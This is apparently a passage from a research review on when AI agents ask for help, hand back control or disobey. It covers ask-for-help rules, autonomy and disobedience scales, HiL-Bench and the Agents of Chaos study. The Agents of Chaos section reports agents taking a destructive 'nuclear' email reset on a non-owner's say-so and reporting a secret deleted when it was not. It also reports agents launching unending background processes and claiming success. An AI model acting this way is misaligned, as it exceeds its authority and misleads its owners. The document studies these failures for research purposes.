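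Avraham and Mirsky conclude that all three rules learned when not to use the oracle, since none came close to 99% failure in Strategy. That conclusion seems too strong for the entropy and utility rules, which also failed about half the time with the teacher, whose advice would have prevented nearly all the failures. More likely, these two rules made little use of either oracle after training. The paper notes that they did not seem to benefit from being able to ask at that stage.

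Unlike the others, the reinforcement-learning rule did much better with the teacher than with the expert. It learned to ask at the point where the agent has to accept a failure. But its results varied widely from run to run, and with the expert it did somewhat worse than an agent that never asked.

In the lunar lander, the entropy and utility rules asked only about 18 and 20 times in 200 steps. The rules' failure rates were 24% to 29%, closer to the 22% of an agent that always asked during training and never afterwards than to the near-zero rate of always asking. Avraham and Mirsky nevertheless call the rules' rates very similar to those of always asking. The advice reduced failed steps but did not improve the landings. The total reward, which scores the landing itself, was 212 without advice and between 206 and 208 with the three rules.

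### Confident errors

The entropy rule's 39.6% failure rate in Combination lock is an average over five test runs. In each run, the agent failed either 0% or 98.5% of the time, and the average is consistent with two runs at the higher rate. Avraham and Mirsky attribute the split to the second step, where the network's choice led either onward or into the dead end.

If the network gives a wrong action a probability of 97% and two alternatives 1.5% each, the agent doesn't ask for help under either rule. Under the utility rule, it doesn't ask because 97% is above the 95% threshold. Under the entropy rule, it doesn't ask because the network's total uncertainty is only about 0.16 (0.22 with base-2 logarithms), so no answer could reduce it by 0.25. If the agent had been unsure, it would have asked and the teacher would have corrected it.

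Avraham and Mirsky warn about this weakness in the entropy rule, and it applies to any rule that relies only on the agent's own confidence. Such a rule can catch only errors the agent suspects. Lowering the threshold for asking helps only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. The utility rule did well in Combination lock probably because the agent kept asking until the network was 95% sure, by which time the teacher had shown it the right sequence. The reinforcement-learning rule uses results instead of confidence, so the agent can learn that acting alone goes badly in a certain state. But it has to fail there first, which is acceptable in a simulation but much less so with a patient.

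More recent systems have the same problem. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied AI models that place puzzle pieces based on a person's descriptions. GPT-4.1 gave its chosen pieces an average probability of 97% but was right only 53% of the time. When the researchers asked it separately how likely each piece was, its average confidence fell to 55%, close to its actual accuracy. But those estimates were only weakly related to which placements were wrong.

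Vague instructions made the models noticeably less certain. Adding similar-looking pieces caused many more errors but hardly changed the models' uncertainty, because a model often became confident in a look-alike instead. Poelitz and colleagues calculated that a rule flagging the more uncertain half of placements would catch 57% to 68% of the wrong ones and also flag 41% to 48% of the right ones. People can't be relied on to notice the errors either. In a study with 210 people, those who saw only the AI's usual messages accepted 78% of its wrong placements. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, report similar behavior in coding agents that continue on a mistaken belief instead of asking.

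### No price on a question

Avraham and Mirsky assume that asking has a downside, but they do not quantify it because it would differ from one setting to another. Instead, they count questions and tune the two thresholds by hand. The reinforcement-learning rule gives a successful step the same reward whether or not the agent asked, so nothing discourages asking. In the lunar lander, this rule asked about 190 times in 200 steps and still failed slightly more often than the rules that asked about 20 times.

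*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) includes such a penalty. The robot explores unfamiliar terrain and can alert a human supervisor, who may show it where to go next. In training, it loses a point if it sends an alert but makes progress without help, or if help arrives and makes no difference. It also learns to predict both its own progress and the benefit of human help. This partly addresses the problem the expert posed in Strategy, because the robot has less reason to ask where past help achieved little.

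Twenty people supervised a real robot while also checking images of objects it had detected. With the learned rule, the robot sent an average of 10.7 alerts per session, compared with 17.0 under a fixed rule that sent one whenever the robot seemed stuck or slow. It also explored more ground, and participants reported a lower workload. Their workload was highest when the robot sent no alerts, since they had to keep watching it. But they did not trust the robot significantly more with the learned rule or find its alerts more useful. As in the pen experiment, the measured burden on people and their opinions of the robot did not change together. Jiang and colleagues chose the one-point penalty themselves and did not use participants' reported workload to train the robot.

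## Handing control back to humans, 2025–2026

The exploration robot tested by Jiang and colleagues kept its task when it called for help, and continued exploring once the supervisor had shown it the way. Even with the learned rule, only 63% of alerts led to an intervention followed by measurable progress, compared with 47% under the fixed rule. The human has to do more in a handover, because they must take over the task itself, perhaps halfway through.

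In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky treats the decision to hand over control as a sign of autonomy. She adapts the levels used for self-driving vehicles into a six-level scale for agents in general, and adds a second scale that describes how an agent at each level might disobey.

| Level | What the agent does | Mirsky's example | Disobedience at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, no autonomy | Follows a fixed program | Factory arm that carries on even if a part is missing | None, though a fault may look like it |
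| L1, support | Supports what a human is doing | Grammar checker that suggests corrections | Steps in with help or a question unprompted |
| L2, occasional autonomy | Carries out well-defined sub-tasks alone | Robot vacuum that needs help with new obstacles | Ignores an unsafe instruction |
| L3, limited autonomy | Works alone in some conditions and decides when to return control | Surgical robot that calls the surgeon back | Takes control from the human for a limited time |
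| L4, full autonomy under constraints | Works alone continuously, but a human can override it | Warehouse robot on a fenced site | Breaks a constraint, such as leaving the site to remove explosives from a fire |
| L5, full autonomy | Works alone in all conditions | Software that runs a farm | Rejects its mission |

Agents at L2 and L3 both depend on a human for part of the work, but differ in who decides when the human steps in. The L2 vacuum gets stuck and waits, while the L3 surgical robot can decide that an operation has departed from the standard procedure and call the surgeon. On this scale, an agent that asks a human to take over has more autonomy than one that waits for orders.

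Mirsky defines L3 by which decisions the agent is allowed to make. She does not explain how the agent would detect that it had reached its limits. For example, a surgical robot with full permission to call the surgeon could still fail to detect that a patient was bleeding.

### Questions and takeovers as disobedience

Mirsky counts clarifying questions as a mild (L1) form of disobedience, and cites her own papers on plan recognition and tool fetching as examples. The label fits them loosely, because the fetcher never received an order it could disobey, and an agent that asks about a goal has not refused anything. She seems to be thinking of the agent's initiative in interrupting someone, which the person may find intrusive.

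The systems in her other L1 examples do more than ask. Electric Elves, an office system from the early 2000s, could reschedule meetings without explicit approval when its users were unavailable. Mirsky also writes that the user of an L1 grammar checker still decides whether to accept a correction. But her example of L1 disobedience is a checker that corrects a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion, which goes beyond support as she defines it.

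At L3, the two scales describe opposite transfers of control. On the first, the surgical robot hands the stitching to the surgeon. In Mirsky's example of L3 disobedience, a human operator is stitching when the robot detects unexpected bleeding and pauses the work. She calls this kind of takeover the "exact opposite" of a self-driving car returning control to its driver. Anyone who rates an agent L3 therefore has to say which scale they mean.

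Most existing examples of L3 disobedience are vehicles that can override their operators. Mirsky attributes this to the clear goals, definite rules and reliable sensor data in navigation. Surgery has fewer clear rules and slower feedback, and she notes that designers in such fields tend to favor compliance.

### Who has the last word

Mirsky proposes three limits for early research on disobedient agents. First, the agent and its human teammates should have fully shared objectives, so guide robots are a better place to start than law enforcement. Second, researchers should clearly define where the agent may act by itself. For example, she says a robot moving among people should always avoid collisions, although earlier in the paper she argues that strict avoidance can hinder a robot's work, as when a nurse walks up to a delivery robot to collect medicine. Third, human designers should keep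 "ultimate control".

By this she means control over the design. Developers, working within regulations, decide the thresholds at which a surgical robot may act by itself in an emergency. The surgeon in the room may not control those thresholds. By definition, a human can override an L4 agent, but Mirsky does not say whether a surgeon could immediately take back control from a robot that had just paused the operation.

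Hornig and Mirsky point out that in the Intelligent Disobedience Game, the follower makes the final decision and the human leader cannot override it. The leader can apply pressure in one way, by repeatedly proposing an action that would reach the goal. The follower loses a point each time it refuses, so a follower that maximizes its score will give in.

That pressure works only because the follower always identifies harmful actions correctly. A real guide robot that mistook a safe crossing for a dangerous one would count each refusal as a success, and repeating the command would not help. If the robot could ask a question, the handler might correct the mistake.

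Hornig and Mirsky discuss cases where the follower mistakenly obeys a harmful command. Such mistakes make safety traps more dangerous than they are in the game. In a safety trap, refusals prevent harm, but no path leads to the goal. If the follower wrongly obeys 1% of harmful commands, a handler who gives 100 of them while trapped has about a 63% chance of coming to harm. Handing the problem to another person after a few refusals would reduce the risk, but the game doesn't allow this.

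Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that people should be able to override some refusals. Their answer depends on the machine's reason for refusing:

- If only the user is at risk, the user may insist.
- If other people are at risk, the user may not.
- If the machine itself could be damaged, or the task is merely inefficient, the user may insist in an emergency.
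- If the objection is legal or ethical, the user may insist after discussing it with the machine, and must accept liability.

Slavkovik and colleagues are inconsistent about the guide robot. They first say that a handler stepping in front of a car should have no choice, but later argue that people may accept risks to themselves. A blind handler can knowingly accept this risk only if the robot has time to warn them that a car is coming. The proposal also requires machines to justify every refusal, which would be easier for a robot planning a route than for one at the curb.

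### Six agents with few restrictions

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) used Mirsky's scale to describe working software agents. Mirsky is one of the paper's 38 authors, so this is not an independent test of the scale. The researchers set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to memory, messaging and other tools. Each agent had an owner and its own virtual machine, and could run commands, send email and edit its own instructions. For two weeks in February 2026, 20 researchers worked with the agents and tried to make them fail.

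Shapira and colleagues concluded that the agents took actions appropriate to L4 with L2 understanding. They could install software and change their own configuration, but they lacked a self-model, a working representation of their own abilities, limits and authority. In one case, an agent given a short-lived request started background processes with no stopping point, then reported success.

Under Mirsky's definition, an L3 agent has the authority to return control. Shapira and colleagues also expect it to recognize when a situation exceeds its competence. Nothing prevented the OpenClaw agents from contacting their owners, but they lacked the judgment to know when they should. A single level cannot describe both an agent's permissions and its judgment when the two differ this much.

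### Asking the wrong person

In the clearest example, an agent asked before acting. Someone who was not its owner had emailed it a secret and wanted the message deleted. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it suggested resetting its whole email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option. The person approved, then approved again when the agent asked a second time, and the agent went ahead. It lost access to its email, and its owner had to set the account up again. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the email provider's server.

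This agent was asking for permission, which is different from asking about a goal or asking for advice. A physician can state their own goal, and anyone with the right knowledge can give good advice, but only someone with authority over the email account could approve the reset. Counting the agent's questions would make it look careful, even though it never asked anyone with that authority.

Shapira and colleagues trace such errors to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a representation of whom the agent serves, who else its actions affect and what it owes each of them. The agents' instructions named their owners, but the agents could not reliably verify who had sent a message. When two of them received a suspicious request, they checked it through the same account whose security was in doubt. They correctly rejected the request, but their check could not have shown whether the account was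 safe.

The agents also asked for too much help with routine work, usually requesting detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act independently. The instruction to check email and respond when appropriate took several days to refine, because one agent kept answering messages it had already answered. Faulty scheduling software made the agents more dependent at first, but even after an update fixed it, they rarely scheduled work for themselves.

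At least one question went to the right person. An agent had moved a file at the request of someone other than its owner, and a second agent warned that the request looked suspicious. The first agent then asked its owner whether it should be stricter, but it had already moved the file.

These cases show that human oversight can fail even when an agent asks for approval, but not how often, because Shapira and colleagues set out to find serious vulnerabilities and did not estimate failure rates. Their L2 rating is also a judgment based on these cases, not the result of a separate test. In a later online version, they add that they gave the agents broader permissions than OpenClaw's defaults and did not follow its security recommendations. OpenClaw's developers advise against letting several people share an agent or giving untrusted people direct access to it. An agent that only its owner could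 contact would have had far fewer chances to ask the wrong person.

### Noticing that something is missing

HiL-Bench measures a narrower ability under more controlled conditions. Trinh and colleagues took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each. A request might ask for "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database without defining "quick". The agents could question a simulated human, which supplied the missing detail if asked about it and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

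With all the details supplied, the four models tested completed 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide what to ask, they completed 5% to 39%. On the programming tasks, their success rates fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. The scoring is strict, because an agent that finds three of four gaps still fails the task. But the models also found only 14% to 61% of the gaps in the database tasks and at most 36% in the programming tasks.

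Trinh and colleagues score questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of questions that concern a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking. An agent that asks about everything gets a low score. For example, if it asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, which gives a score of 14.5%.

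Agents also could not ask all their questions at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. An approval step at the start of a job would miss most of these gaps.

When they failed, the GPT models mostly kept acting on mistaken beliefs, the same confident error that made Avraham and Mirsky's entropy rule fail. Claude more often recognized that it was stuck. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, it acknowledged this in its reasoning but submitted an answer anyway. A better self-model would not be enough for such an agent, because it also has to act on what it recognizes.

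Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, the model also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. After training, it asked better questions and completed more of the tasks held back for testing. Training on database tasks also improved its programming results, and vice versa, which suggests that it had learned something general about noticing gaps.

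The simulated human was always available, correct and the right person to ask, so the benchmark does not test whether an agent can identify the person with authority or hand over a task it should not continue. All four models date from early 2026 or before, so the exact scores may not hold for newer ones.

### Many agents, one person

In November 2026, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues wrote in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that an agent must decide when to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or transfer control. Their example is a personal assistant that may move a routine appointment but should not cancel an important meeting without approval. If it asks about everything, it stops being useful. Passing a decision to a human also helps little if that person lacks the time, context or expertise to make it.

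In a 2026 research agenda, Mirsky and nine co-authors suggest that agents weigh whether an action is reversible, what they have permission to do and whether a human is available. They also want users to be able to set limits without specifying every action, and say an agent's growing autonomy should not replace those limits. Mirsky's 2025 paper emphasized designers and left the role of users largely open. The 2026 paper does not test its proposals.

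Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, work out part of the problem mathematically. In their model, several agents share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent that lacks a detail can search existing records, ask the person, or continue with work that does not depend on it. It can also withdraw a question if it finds the answer first. The aim is to minimize the expected total cost:

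E[ Σᵢ (wᵢCᵢ + cᵢSᵢ + κᵢQᵢ) + ηH ]

For each task i, C is the number of periods until it is finished, S is the number of searches, and Q is the number of questions submitted. H is the number of answers the person gives. The costs are w for a period's delay, c for a search, κ for an interruption, and η for an answer.

An agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the missing detail has a 50% chance of being in the records and the person is available half the time. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, which leaves a 50% chance that the person has to answer. An agent with one unit of other work left should ask immediately and work while the person answers, even though this raises the chance that the person has to answer to 75%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent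 uses someone's attention. By the same reasoning, the number of questions the OpenClaw agents asked is not enough to conclude that they asked too many.

Which question the person should answer first also depends on what other tasks are waiting. Suppose task A is urgent but its missing detail is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent but its missing detail probably isn't in the records. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A's question first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, they should answer B's first, because A's agent will probably find the detail itself, leaving the person free for the third task.

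Wang and colleagues' method estimates, for each pair of tasks, how much they delay each other by sharing the person. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible, and 18% to 31% below that of three simple rules, such as always asking. They also tested it on language-model agents making purchasing decisions. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, the method cost an average of 11% less than a version that ignored competition between the agents, though the saving varied widely across the ten cases in that setting. There was little or no saving when the person was always available.

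The agents in this model never act on a guess, and the person's answers are always correct. The method can put questions in a better order, but it cannot help when an agent guesses wrong instead of asking.
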